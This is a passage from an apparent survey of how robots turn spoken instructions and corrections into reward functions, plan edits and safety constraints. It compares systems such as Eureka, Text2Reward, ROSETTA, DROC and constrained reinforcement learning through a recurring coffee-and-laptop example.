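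Fixed terms make the system more stable but less flexible. Engineers need a new template for each type of robot body, and the reward can't change during a task. The system could turn "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" into a target distance only if it already had a suitable term. A term of the form h − ψ wouldn't work, because it would hold the cup exactly 30 centimetres from the laptop instead of at least 30.

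In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes the entire reward program. It receives an outline of the robot's world in Python, some useful functions and, in one version, an example reward function from another task. The system runs the code and sends any error messages back to GPT-4. This feedback reduced the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost none. A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the reward to train a controller. Because the code can include conditions, it can reward reaching for a cube first, then gripping it, then lifting it.

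The researchers compared these programs with rewards that experts had written and tuned for the same benchmarks. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards led to similar or better success rates and learning speed. Simulated robots also learned six new movements, including a back flip, with success rates of 94% to 100%. The researchers judged the success of these movements from videos.

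One generated reward for opening a door did better than the expert's, partly because it omitted the last stage, in which the robot has to steady the door. The robot learned faster as a result.

Text2Reward also lets a person watch a video of the trained robot and comment on it. Xie and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%, provided the first program had been written with an example to follow. Comments helped less when the first program was poor. In the second, a four-legged robot told to lie down did so the wrong way up, and one comment about which way its torso should face fixed this.

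The researchers wrote these comments themselves. They looked only at the video and the learning curve, as an ordinary user would, but they knew much more than an ordinary user about what makes a reward work. Each round also required new training, which took about half an hour on one benchmark and up to ten hours on the other, so a user who corrected a robot in the morning might not see an improvement until the evening.

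The third system, *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), generates many programs and keeps the best. It gives GPT-4 the simulator's source code with any existing reward removed. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and the system trains a controller with each one. The system scores every controller with a success measure F, then gives GPT-4 the best program and a record of how each reward term changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 variations. Each run has five rounds, and the system does five runs from scratch, for a total of 400 programs per task.

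F shows only how well the robot did, while the record of individual terms can reveal problems such as a penalty that never changed during training and so did not affect what the robot learned. When the researchers removed this record from the method, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

Eureka beat the expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, which involved 10 types of robot. The average improvement was 52% on a scale adjusted for each task. With additional training on easier movements, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen.

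| | Language to Rewards | Text2Reward | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes | Weights and targets for fixed terms | A whole program | Many whole programs |
| Source of behaviour | Planner | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
| Main comparison | Ready-made movements | Expert-written rewards | Expert-written rewards |
| Main result | 90% of 17 tasks, against 50% | As good or better on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks | Better on 83% of 29 tasks |
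| Source of feedback | User watching the robot | User watching a video, on two tasks | Success measure F |

### What Eureka's score measures

In Eureka, people had already defined the goal before the language model wrote anything, so the result isn't evidence that the model understood what people asked for. The benchmarks supplied the score F along with the tasks. On the 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, F is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. Ma and colleagues define their problem as finding the reward program that trains the controller with the highest F.

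The model had to make that goal easier to learn, because a robot that gets a reward only on success may never succeed often enough to learn from it. But searching over many programs can hide how often the model misreads the goal. If only one program in ten rewards the right thing, a batch of 16 independent attempts will still contain at least one good program about 81% of the time, and F will identify it. Across the first batches of five separate runs, the chance of at least one good program is above 99.9%. A user without F would need another way to pick it out.

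For the coffee robot, F would have to count spills on the laptop. Whoever wrote F would need to decide whether a near miss is a failure and whether the phone matters too, because the owner's sentence leaves both questions open.

Text2Reward's main results are somewhat better evidence of understanding, because the system doesn't use a success measure to choose among programs. But the requests were short and fairly clear, such as to push a chair to a marked position.

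Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people want and is unavailable for many tasks. They therefore tried replacing the automatic feedback with a person's written comments, and used this version to teach a simulated humanoid to run. They then showed 20 people unfamiliar with the project two videos in random order, one of this humanoid and one of a humanoid trained with the best reward that Eureka had found using F. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran a little slower. The researchers describe its gait as safer and more stable, which the person had asked for in the comments.

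This part of the paper bears most directly on learning from corrections, and it covers a single behaviour. The 20 viewers wrote no comments, so they could judge which run looked better but not whether the robot had done what they asked. The result still shows that selecting a controller for its F score can produce one that most people like less.

Another experiment started Eureka's search from a human-written reward. On every task tested, the final reward was better than both the human's version and the one Eureka produced alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which measurements matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. If so, the owner can reliably say that the laptop matters but is poorly placed to choose the 10 in the program's laptop line.

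Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, remove the need for a human-supplied F. In their system, LEARN-Opt, language models derive measures of success from a written description of the robot and its objective, and the system uses these to rank the programs. Cardenoso and Caarls report results comparable to or better than Eureka's, but they also find that the average program fails, so the system needs several runs to produce a good one.

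LEARN-Opt saves engineers work, but it also removes an independent check on the reward. If the language model interprets "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" as "keep the cup upright", it could make the same mistake in both the reward and the measure of success. A robot that carried a level cup over the keyboard would then receive the highest score.

### Casual remarks and changing goals

People also change their minds about the task. *ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, argues that earlier systems are designed for cleanly phrased requests and a fixed goal that feedback only refines. The ROSETTA system has to respond to each new remark in a single step, even if the remark contradicts an earlier one.

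In one of their examples, a robot is pushing a ball towards a target. The user asks whether it can start further back, watches the next attempt, and then says, "no, get it to the center." The "no" rejects the robot's performance but not its goal, and the earlier request still applies although the user didn't repeat it. ROSETTA deals with such remarks in three stages:

1. GPT-4o looks at images and measurements from the last attempt, along with earlier remarks, and rewrites the new remark in full. Here the result is that the robot failed to push the ball to the centre and should do so while still starting further back.
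2. GPT-4o divides the task into stages and describes in words what the reward should encourage in each.
3. Another model, o1-mini, turns this plan into several versions of the code, with the help of a checklist of advice on reward design.

The system trains controllers from some of these versions, and the user picks a favourite from the videos.

Paid online workers gave the system 116 remarks about a simulated robot arm, in sequences of two to four. In 86% of cases they were more satisfied with the new behaviour than with the old. Their satisfaction held up fairly well over a sequence. However, mistakes from earlier steps sometimes carried over because the model could see the previous reward code.

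Srivastava and colleagues compared ROSETTA with Eureka and Text2Reward, giving the two older systems the same kind of remark and one round to respond. People were more satisfied with ROSETTA when a remark changed the task, but it had no clear advantage when a remark only corrected how well the robot was doing the same task. Both older systems were designed for several rounds of feedback, so a single round puts them at a disadvantage, though it is closer to what an impatient user would allow.

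"Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" adds a requirement to the original request for coffee, so it is the kind of remark that ROSETTA handled better. ROSETTA's first stage would presumably turn it into something like "deliver the coffee as before, but keep the cup away from the laptop".

Srivastava and colleagues also object to using success rates to measure how well a system follows people's preferences. The success rate here is how often the robot meets the success condition in the generated program. If the model wrote the wrong condition, a 100% success rate means the robot does the wrong thing every time.

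Their data support this. When people chose their favourite video, they picked the controller with the highest success rate only 66% of the time. A version of the system that skipped the first stage and passed the user's words on unchanged had good success rates, but people were less satisfied with it. The model often ignored oddly phrased remarks and returned the previous reward almost unaltered, so the robot kept doing a task it was already good at.

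The opposite also happened. One user asked the robot to push a ball to a place on the table next to a bin, and preferred a video in which the arm gently pushed the ball but didn't get it there, from a controller with a success rate of zero. The alternatives with high success rates picked the ball up and put it down in the right place. The user cared more about the pushing than about the position, but the user's remark didn't make this clear.

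The researchers use three measures. People rate the behaviour on video, roboticists read the code and judge whether it matches the remark, and the success rate shows whether the reward is learnable. People's ratings depend on what the video shows, so if the simulated table has a laptop but no phone, the owner can be fully satisfied with a reward that leaves phones unprotected.

### A reward written once and never revised

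All the systems so far improve their first attempt through search, comments or both. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write five candidate rewards for each task, kept the one that ran best and froze it. They didn't let the model revise it because they wanted to know whether a single untuned reward was already a useful starting point.

One task was to make a simulated two-legged robot "walk normally". GPT-5 received the simulator's code without its reward function. The code included a standing height of 1.2 metres and a walking speed of 1 metre per second. The reward it wrote was, in essence,

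R = G(speed) + 0.5 × uprightness + 0.5 × G(height)

where G is a bell curve that equals 1 at the target value and falls off on both sides. The model had picked three sensible quantities: speed, posture and height. The benchmark's own reward uses the same three.

The two rewards combine those quantities differently, however. The benchmark multiplies posture by a term for speed, while GPT-5 added them. The benchmark also gives full marks for any speed of at least 1 metre per second, while a bell curve penalises anything faster. The formulas give these scores for a robot that is upright and at the right height:

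| Speed (metres per second) | GPT-5's reward, % of maximum | Benchmark's reward, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 17 |
| 0.25 | 51 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 58 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 57 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 |

With GPT-5's reward, standing still earns half of the maximum, the same as moving at 2 metres per second. The more serious problem for learning, shown at the top of the table, is that a robot that starts to move gains almost nothing until it reaches a fair speed. But it can gain a lot by standing up straight, so early training pushes it towards standing still.

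The penalty for speed is a fault only by the benchmark's standard, since a person who asks a robot to walk normally may well not want it to run. If so, GPT-5's version is closer to the request. The reward for standing still is harder to defend, however the request is interpreted.

Cao and colleagues didn't rely on the generated reward alone. They added a correction, which a neural network learned from choices between pairs of short clips:

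total reward = generated reward + learned correction

Correcting a starting reward worked very well on the robot-arm tasks with full measurements, where GPT-5's rewards were the best of the three starting points tested. On the walking tasks, the robot learned more slowly than with a simple hand-written penalty for not being upright, because the correction first had to cancel the reward for standing still.

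The correction can repair even a badly wrong initial reward. When the researchers reversed the sign of a hand-written reward for pressing a button with a robot arm, the robot still reached a 100% success rate. But the repair took a lot of feedback. The standard budget for that task was 5,000 comparisons, and in the main experiments a program generated them from the benchmark's own reward. In a smaller test on opening a window, which also started from a hand-written reward, five volunteers made 400 comparisons.

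A coffee robot could use the same approach, starting from the coffee program and asking the owner to compare pairs of trips past the laptop. The owner would not need to see the code, but might have to watch several hundred trips.

### Who can find the fault, and when

People can read reward code, unlike a reward stored in the weights of a neural network, and Ma et al. and Xie et al. both cite this as an advantage. A reader can find some faults before the robot moves, such as a plus sign in front of the laptop penalty or a missing line about the phone.

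Understanding a reward function written as code requires programming knowledge, which most owners lack. Knowing reinforcement learning also helps, but even specialists find rewards hard to get right. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. They had written the code themselves and still had to run it to find out what it would do.

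Each term of the walking reward looks reasonable, and the fault appears only when someone works out the total for a robot that isn't moving. Cao and colleagues explained the slow learning by comparing GPT-5's formula with the benchmark's, but an owner at home has no correct version to compare against. A reader could check every line of the coffee program and still miss the repeated bonus, because it depends on a simulator setting.

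Readers can also reject good code. In a few cases, Eureka's reward was negatively correlated with the expert's, yet the robot did much better on F. An expert reviewing those programs by eye might well have rejected them.

Some systems use a second language model to review the reward code. Cardenoso and Caarls describe one called Auto MC-Reward, in which a "critic" checks each program before the robot uses it. Such a critic can review hundreds of programs without fatigue, but it may share the first model's assumptions about what the user wants.

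An owner who can't program may find it most useful to check the plain-language text that the system produces before the code. Language to Rewards describes the intended motion, and ROSETTA rewrites the user's remark in full. A system could show the owner either text before training starts, much as it might ask a clarifying question. The owner could then object that the phone matters too, and no training would have to be repeated.

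The code can still go wrong after the owner approves the sentence summarizing it. "Keep the cup 30 centimetres from the laptop" is a fair summary of the laptop line in the coffee program, but with the 20-step simulation the robot still goes over the keyboard. Anyone watching a single simulated trip would see the fault, provided the simulated table has a laptop on it.

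## Corrections to a robot's plan

Rewriting a reward function is a slow way to deal with a cup that is already moving towards a laptop. The owner may only want the robot to take a different route. A correction can change any of three things:

- the plan, which is the sequence of moves the robot is about to make;
- the objective, which is the reward or cost function that the planner used to choose those moves;
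- the policy, which is the rule, often a neural network, that the robot uses to choose actions in future situations.

Suppose the owner shouts, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and the robot moves the cup to the left. If only the plan has changed, the robot may carry coffee over the laptop the next day. If the objective has changed, the planner will avoid the laptop wherever it is, as long as the robot keeps that objective. If the policy has changed, the robot may have learned to avoid the laptop, or only to move left at that end of the table.

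Corrections also differ in how long they should last. "Go left of the bottle" and "Keep away from the bottle" can prevent the same collision. The first gives the arm a place to pass through, so it stops applying once the arm has been there. The second should hold for the whole trip and probably for later ones.

A program that confuses the two will behave oddly. Suppose the planner minimises the distance to a mug, and the point to the left of the bottle is 40 centimetres from the mug. If the program adds the distance to that point and never removes it, the sum of the two distances is 40 centimetres everywhere on the straight line from the point to the mug, so minimising the sum doesn't move the arm on to the mug. If the program instead drops "Keep away from the bottle" as soon as the arm is clear, the next move may take the arm back towards the bottle.

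### A cost map and a mask

Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, trained a neural network to tell these two kinds of correction apart. Their robot arm has a planner that keeps recalculating its next moves to minimise

total cost = task cost + base cost + language cost

The task cost is typically the straight-line distance to a target. The base cost penalises collisions and movements that the joints can't make. The language cost comes from the user's corrections and is zero until the user gives one.

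The planner can get stuck because it finds only the best nearby moves. If a box stands between the arm and the target, every small step around the box may increase the distance to the target, so the arm stops in front of the box. A person can see the way around and say, "Go to the left of the box."

The system handles a correction as follows:

1. The network receives a picture of the table from above, the position of the robot's hand, and the sentence.
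2. It produces a cost map, which gives every position in the picture a number. Lower numbers mark places where the hand should go. A second map does the same for speed.
3. It also produces a mask, which gives every position a one or a zero.
4. The program multiplies the cost map by the mask and passes the result to the planner.

The network learns to produce the masks from its training examples. For a sentence like "Go to the left of the box", the example contains a successful path along which the cost falls steadily. The mask is one on the path and zero everywhere else. For "Stay away from the box", the cost rises towards the centre of the box, and the mask is one everywhere.

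The program then uses the mask to classify the correction. If the mask is all ones, the program treats the correction as a lasting constraint and adds its cost to a list that stays in force. If the mask contains zeros, the program treats the correction as a temporary goal. It switches off the task cost until the hand has almost reached the new goal, then switches it back on, which avoids the stalemate between the bottle and the mug. The paper's printed algorithm is less clear, since it leaves the task cost in the sum while the temporary goal is active. The list can hold several constraints, so a user can ask the arm both to slow down and to keep away from the bottle.

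Sharma and colleagues say that the program adds constraints "permanently", but in their algorithm the list starts empty with every new task. An instruction such as "Stay away from the bottle" therefore lasts only until the arm reaches its target, and the user has to repeat it for the next task. The constraints are also penalties rather than strict limits, since the planner can trade them against other costs.

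### How well the corrections worked

In simulation, the planner alone failed on 6.4% of problems. One correction repaired 81% of those failures, and a second raised that to 93%. Overall success rose from 94% to 99%.

These figures measure how well a few words can help a stuck planner. The planner already had the exact coordinates of its target and only needed a detour, so the test provides little evidence about whether the system understands what people want. When the researchers described the target in words instead of giving its coordinates, the success rate was 65% overall and 29% on the problems the planner had failed to solve.

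They also broke down the results by type of sentence, using problems that the planner could solve with coordinates.

| Type of correction | Success, all paths | Success, long paths |
|---|---|---|
| Faster or slower | 100% | – |
| Stay away from an object | 95% | – |
| Go above an object | 77% | 40% |
| Go in front of an object | 76% | – |
| Go below an object | 66% | 46% |
| Go to the right of an object | 49% | 17% |
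| Go to the left of an object | 45% | 12% |
| Go behind an object | 20% | 18% |

Lasting corrections were easier for the network. It can stay away from a bottle by finding the bottle and raising the cost around it, but going left of the bottle requires it to draw an unbroken path to the right spot. Most failures came from gaps in the mask or a few wrong pixels along that path. The mask still helped, since success fell from 69% to 58% without it.

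All the training scenes used the same four objects: a box of crackers, a bottle of bleach, a tin of Spam and a bottle of mustard. On a real arm, the system handled 17 of 20 new phrasings but only 4 of 10 new objects. It recognised a plate and a fork but not a book or a banana, so it might well miss a laptop. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" is also an unfamiliar kind of sentence for the network, because it names an outcome instead of a place. At best, the network would produce a mask of all ones and a high cost around the laptop, which would protect the laptop only until the robot delivered the cup.

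### What the robot keeps

Other researchers chose different places to put a correction, and this largely determines how long it lasts.

*No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) presents LILAC, a system in which the user drives a robot arm with a joystick and the user's words determine what the joystick does. After "Pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick moves the hand towards the book. If the book then meets the shelf at the wrong angle, the user can say "Tilt down a little bit", and the stick now tilts the hand. Each correction goes on top of a stack, and the user presses a button to remove it once the problem is solved.

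Twelve people completed more tasks with LILAC than with the same kind of joystick control without corrections, or with a robot that had learned to act alone from the same demonstrations. LILAC keeps nothing of a correction after the button press. It interprets only the latest remark, so it can't interpret "undo that" or "no, the other way". The coffee owner's shout could at most change the joystick so that it moved the cup away from the laptop, and the owner would still have to steer.

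In *Yell At Your Robot*, a correction can last much longer because Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) use it to change the policy. Their two-armed robot has two neural networks. The first takes in camera images and outputs a short command in words every four seconds, such as "pick up the sponge". The second turns each command into movement. A person who sees a mistake says "stop" and gives a different command, which temporarily replaces the first network's command. The system records the person's words with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the interruption, and the researchers later retrain the first network on these recordings.

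The tasks were packing three objects into a small plastic bag, preparing a bag of trail mix, and cleaning sweets off a plate. People without a background in robotics or computer science gave the corrections. Success at the stages of these tasks rose by 15 to 50 percentage points while someone was correcting the robot. After retraining, success without help was 15 to 45 points above the original level. The robot began to correct itself, for example by generating an instruction to open the gripper wider before trying another grasp.

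The first network learns a habit of giving a particular command when the cameras show a similar scene, but the recordings contain no reason for the command. Shi and colleagues mention "I want more M&M's in my trail mix bag" as a remark that the robot can follow. In the training data, that remark would look just like a correction of a mistake, so a retrained robot could start giving everybody extra M&M's. To remove the habit, somebody would have to delete the recording and retrain the network.

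The second network also needs to have learned a movement that matches the words. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" would probably match none, so the owner would do better to say "move left". After enough of these corrections and some retraining, the robot might move left by itself whenever it detected the cup near the laptop.

*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes DROC, a system that stores corrections as text, which people can read and edit. DROC uses a language model to plan and to write the robot's code. In the paper's main example, the user asks a one-armed robot to put scissors in a closed drawer, and the robot goes to pick up the scissors first. The user says, "You should open the drawer first." The robot then misses the drawer handle, and the user says, "Move a little bit to the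 right," followed by "a bit more".

The language model first classifies each correction. The remark about opening the drawer concerns the plan, so the model writes a new plan. The other two concern how to carry out a single step, so the model writes new code for that step. It also works out whether a remark depends on an earlier one, as "a bit more" does. LILAC interprets each remark on its own, so it cannot use the earlier one.

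After each step or plan, the model summarises what might be useful later. It can store a fact about the robot ("the robot can only grasp one thing at a time"), a condition of the task, a user preference, or a number such as how far to pull a drawer. For a new task, it looks for stored tasks with a similar meaning and then compares pictures of the objects, since two drawers with the same name may have different handles. DROC needed half as many corrections in the first round as systems that write robot code directly, and few or none after two rounds.

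DROC could store the coffee remark as a user preference, "keep drinks away from the laptop", which would be available for every task. It could also store the remark as a condition of the task "bring the coffee". DROC would then retrieve it only for tasks that the language model classified as similar, which might not include watering a plant on the same desk.

*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each correction into a short rule or piece of code. The language model receives all of these, rather than a selection, every time it writes a program. In a test with six people, the robot first had to place a cup upright on a table and then a box upright on a shelf. When it kept the rules from the first task, it needed 0.83 corrections per trial on the second, compared with 4.67 when it started afresh, and three of the six people didn't have to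 correct it at all.

The content of the corrections mattered too. On eight other tasks, the robot succeeded in an average of 81% of trials after up to five rounds of corrections from a human expert. When an AI model that could see the scene wrote the corrections, the average was 38%.

### Revising the plan before the robot moves

A user can correct a robot's plan before the robot moves, rather than correcting the robot during the task. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for this. A camera finds the objects on a table, and the program places copies of them in a simulation. The user types a request, and GPT-5.1 writes a plan as a list of steps such as "pick" and "pour". After watching the simulated robot carry out the plan, the user can reword the request, reorder the steps or type in new positions. Once the plan looks right, the user runs it on the real robot.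 The interface saves earlier versions so the user can return to them.

Thirty-five people tried three versions of the interface. One hid the plan and only let people reword their instructions. Another showed the main steps but didn't allow editing. The full version showed every step and let people edit the plan.

| | Plan hidden | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control | 3.15 | 3.50 |
| Transparency | 4.34 | 4.77 |
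| Revisions per task | 3.7 | 6.9 |

People felt more in control with the full version and understood the robot better. Showing only the main steps made no significant difference. The full version also felt like more work than the one with only the main steps, and task success and ease of use did not differ significantly among the three versions. The study shows that people like being able to edit a plan, but it does not show that editing improves the robot's performance.

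Some participants said that typing a position was easier than describing it. Six participants complained that similar requests led to different plans. This inconsistency is a particular problem for corrections, because rewording a request to fix one step can change steps that were already right.

*A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, 2025) starts from a plan that a program extracts from one video of a person doing the task. Positions estimated from camera images can be wrong, so the plan often contains mistakes. In one example, the program estimated that the spout of a jug was below the rim of a glass, and the robot knocked the jug into the glass.

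To make such mistakes visible, the system translates the numbers in the plan into words. A position becomes something like "right rim, below, tilting 45°". The user says what should be different, GPT-4o edits the words, and the system translates them back into numbers. GPT-4o changed "below" to "above" when the user asked the robot to pour without touching the glass, and reduced the final tilt from 90° to 60° when the user asked for less water.

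Ten people, four of whom had never programmed a robot, then used the system to extend a plan for wiping half a tray so that the robot would wipe all of it. Everyone ended up with a working plan, after an average of 2.4 requests. Of the 24 requests, 17 gave fully satisfactory results, four gave partly satisfactory results, and three failed. After a failure, people restored the previous plan and tried again.

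The researchers also tried 20 requests, written by GPT-4o, to pour either more or less water. Three failed. One of them, "Could you leave a little less space in the glass?", made the robot pour less instead of more, perhaps because the model reacted to the word "less".

If told "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", this system might slow the arm down without changing its path. Merlo and colleagues suggest that a remark such as "the cup is full" could have that effect. Moving the cup slowly makes a spill less likely, but the cup would still pass over the laptop.

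In two of the partly satisfactory cases, the model made changes that nobody asked for. *One Word, Different Action*, a 2026 benchmark for real robots, tests for this kind of fault and for corrections that have no effect. It keeps the scene and the available actions the same and changes only the instruction. Some of these changes in wording should alter the robot's decision, and others should not.

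A temporary correction also has to end at the right moment. *Replanning Human–Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision–Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual–Correction* (Kato, Kiyokawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot assistant for assembly work that responds to remarks such as "Move a little more to the left" and "Take a bigger one". The robot keeps a history of instructions and actions until the task is over, since "bigger" only makes sense relative to the last tool. After each movement, an AI model compares before-and-after pictures to check whether the robot has done what the person asked.

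That check often went wrong. The real robot succeeded in 10 of 15 position changes and 6 of 8 tool changes, and the researchers attribute the failures mainly to poor light or to the arm blocking the camera's view. The model then detected no change, and the robot tried to follow the same remark again. In a longer simulated test, adding the check reduced the success rate from 100% to 72% with one of the language models. LILAC avoids this problem by giving the user a button. Sharma and colleagues avoid it by measuring how close the hand is to the temporary goal, but a remark such as "a little more to the left" doesn't specify a point to which a program could measure the distance.

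### When should a correction stop applying?

Suppose the owner says, "Keep the coffee away from that shelf today, the paint is wet," and is right about the paint. The table shows how each system would probably handle the remark if it interpreted the words correctly.

| System | Where the remark goes | The next day |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | The cost function for the current task | Gone, and already gone on the second trip of the same day |
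| Cui and colleagues | The joystick controls | Gone since the user pressed the button |
| Shi and colleagues | The training data | After retraining, the robot may avoid the shelf indefinitely |
| Zha and colleagues | A stored note, which the robot looks up for similar tasks | Depends on whether the note includes the word "today" |
| Chen and colleagues | A stored rule, which the robot loads for every task | Same |
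| Merlo and colleagues | The steps of one plan | Still there if the owner reuses the plan |

None of these fits the request exactly. The mask in Sharma and colleagues' system offers two choices, and neither means "until this evening". The two systems that store text have the best chance of handling the request, because a written note can include a time limit. The language model still has to keep the word "today" when it summarises the remark, and the robot has to detect later that the day has passed.

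Two corrections can also conflict, sometimes because the user has changed their mind, and the right response depends on whether the second replaces the first. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a robot that keeps a profile of its user, and tests it by having it make sandwiches from toast, lettuce and ham. The user mentions a preference in one conversation, the researchers restart the program, and the user then says only, "Make me a sandwich." In another version of the test, the user revises their diet in a further conversation before making the request, so the robot has to act on the newer preference.

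In other cases, the second remark is only an exception to the first. A user might say, "Keep away from the bottle," and a minute later, "Go to the left of the bottle." Sharma and colleagues' program would add the two costs. In a simplified example, one cost is the distance to a point 10 centimetres to the left of the bottle, and the other is minus the distance to the bottle. At the point itself, the sum is 0 − 10 = −10. Twenty centimetres further left, it is 20 − 30 = −10. Moving from there to the point doesn't lower the total cost, so the hand may never get close enough to complete the temporary goal, and the robot would then never return to its original task.

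LILAC's stack suits exceptions better, because only the latest correction should apply and the earlier one should return when the user removes the latest. In the system for repairing plans from video, the language model receives only the newest request and the current plan, so an earlier correction remains only as a detail in the plan, such as "above". The model could later reverse that detail with no record that someone had asked for it.

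Corrections are hardest to handle when the reason for them no longer applies. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey of robots that learn from examples and remarks without retraining, describes a connector that jams during assembly. A robot might overcome the resistance with a particular adjustment, but if the next connector jams because it is misaligned, the same adjustment is wrong. The survey recommends storing the robot's observations and the outcome along with the repair, so that the robot can check whether the same conditions hold. It also notes that lessons become outdated at different times. A new tool can invalidate a lesson about force without changing the order of the assembly steps.

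DROC can store some corrections along with the condition under which they apply. One of its examples is the rule that scissors can't go in a full drawer. Once somebody empties the drawer, the rule no longer prevents the robot from using it, provided the robot's record of the drawer is up to date. If DROC had instead stored "put the scissors on the table", the robot would keep putting them there even when the drawer was empty.

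A cost based on distance from the laptop has a similar advantage. If the owner takes the laptop to work, the cost no longer applies and the robot goes back to the short path, whereas a robot that has learned to swing left may still do so. But if the laptop breaks and the owner starts using it as a tray for cups, the distance cost will still keep the coffee away from it. The robot would need to have stored the reason for the correction, which the owner never mentioned, and to know that the laptop is broken to work out that the correction no longer matters.

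## Turning a sentence into a constraint

Sharma and colleagues add each lasting correction as a term in the planner's objective, so a large enough improvement in the other terms can outweigh it. An owner who shouts, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" probably doesn't want the robot to trade the laptop's safety for a shorter trip. Other researchers turn sentences like this into limits that the robot keeps separate from its reward, and some build programs that enforce the limits at every step.

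### Penalties, budgets and hard constraints

Suppose the laptop is on a desk, and the owner has told the robot not to carry drinks across it. Crossing the desk earns the robot 10, because the coffee arrives hot. The detour earns 6. An engineer could build the ban into the robot in three ways:

- A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every crossing.
- A hard constraint removes every plan that crosses the desk before the planner compares rewards.
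- A budget allows crossings, but only up to a certain number on average.

| Rule | Crossing | Detour | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 6 | Crosses |
| Penalty of 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 6 | Takes the detour |
| Hard constraint | Ruled out | 6 | Takes the detour |
| Budget of 0.25 crossings per trip | 10 | 6 | Crosses on one trip in four |

Any penalty above 4 keeps the robot off the desk, but that threshold depends on the other rewards. If the owner is in a hurry and crossing is worth 15, a robot with a penalty of 5 will cross again. The hard constraint rules out crossing regardless of the reward, so the robot stays off the desk even when the owner is in a hurry.

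Researchers call the version with a budget a constrained Markov decision process. It adds a second function, C, to the usual set-up. C is usually 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise, and it stays separate from the reward R. The robot then has to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R] subject to E[Σ γᵗ C] ≤ h

where E means the average over many runs, γ is the discount rate and h is the budget. The limit applies to the average, so a robot with a budget of 0.25 can cross the desk every fourth morning, averaging a reward of 7, and still satisfy it.

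An enormous penalty can stop the robot from attempting the task. Suppose that on one detour in a hundred, somebody bumps the robot and the cup ends up over the desk. With a penalty of 1,000, the detour is worth 6 − 10 = −4 on average, so the robot does better by staying in the kitchen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) warns that large penalties can make training unstable and produce a robot that refuses to move. A hard constraint that rules out any risk would also keep the robot in the kitchen. A budget of 0.01 allows the detour but no deliberate crossings, which is why researchers often accept a limit that sounds weaker than a ban.

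### Learning what a sentence forbids

Yang, Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict C and h from a sentence. They tested it in HazardWorld, a benchmark they built with two simulated settings. In one, an agent collects objects on a grid with squares of lava, water and grass. In the other, a simple robot drives to a goal among obstacles, some of which move.

Online workers wrote 984 sentences for the grid and 2,381 for the robot, of three kinds:

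- Budgetary sentences limit how often the agent may enter a kind of square, for example lava at most five times.
- Relational sentences set a minimum distance, as in "Water will hurt you if you are two steps or less from them."
- Sequential sentences apply only after some event, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

The network, called the constraint interpreter, takes in the sentence and the agent's view, which is 7 by 7 squares on the grid. It outputs a map with a one on every forbidden square, and the number of violations the sentence allows. For sequential sentences, it also tracks where the agent has been, so the water squares change from zero to one once the agent has stepped on grass. A second network chooses the moves, using the map and a running count of violations beyond the allowed number.

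The researchers first trained the interpreter on random walks labelled with the true forbidden squares. They then trained the second network with an algorithm that alternates between raising the reward and bringing the agent back within its budget. To test the agent on new tasks, they changed the rewards (a key that had been worth 3 was now worth −3), used sentences it had never seen, and stopped telling it when it broke a rule.

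In the most favourable comparisons, the agent earned 11 times the reward of the alternatives, with 1.8 times fewer violations. The main alternative, a single network that took in both the sentence and the view, failed in most cases on the grid to learn to collect rewards at all, and a ratio of 11 is easy to reach against a score near zero. The map itself clearly helped, since violations beyond the budget rose by two thirds without it. Yang, Hu and colleagues describe the benchmark as far from solved and leave methods that allow no violations to future work.

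One advantage of this design is that the limit still applies when the task changes. An agent that has learned to interpret "stay two steps from water" can follow that rule while collecting different objects, and it can follow two rules at once by adding their maps together.

"Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" is closest to a relational sentence with a budget of zero, but it gives no distance, so the interpreter would have to choose the size of the forbidden zone itself. The workers in the study, by contrast, knew the exact object and number because the researchers supplied both and asked them only for the wording.

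Training the interpreter also required someone to write the true C for every sentence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) has language models estimate the cost instead. *From Text to Trajectory* (2024) argues that earlier methods could not handle every kind of written constraint in one framework, and adds a way to identify which steps of a path are responsible for a violation. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes the same mathematics for agents that produce text, with rules such as "Do not reveal private data". All of this work relies on a network's estimate to turn the sentence into a limit, and nobody can check that estimate by reading it.

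### Always, never and until

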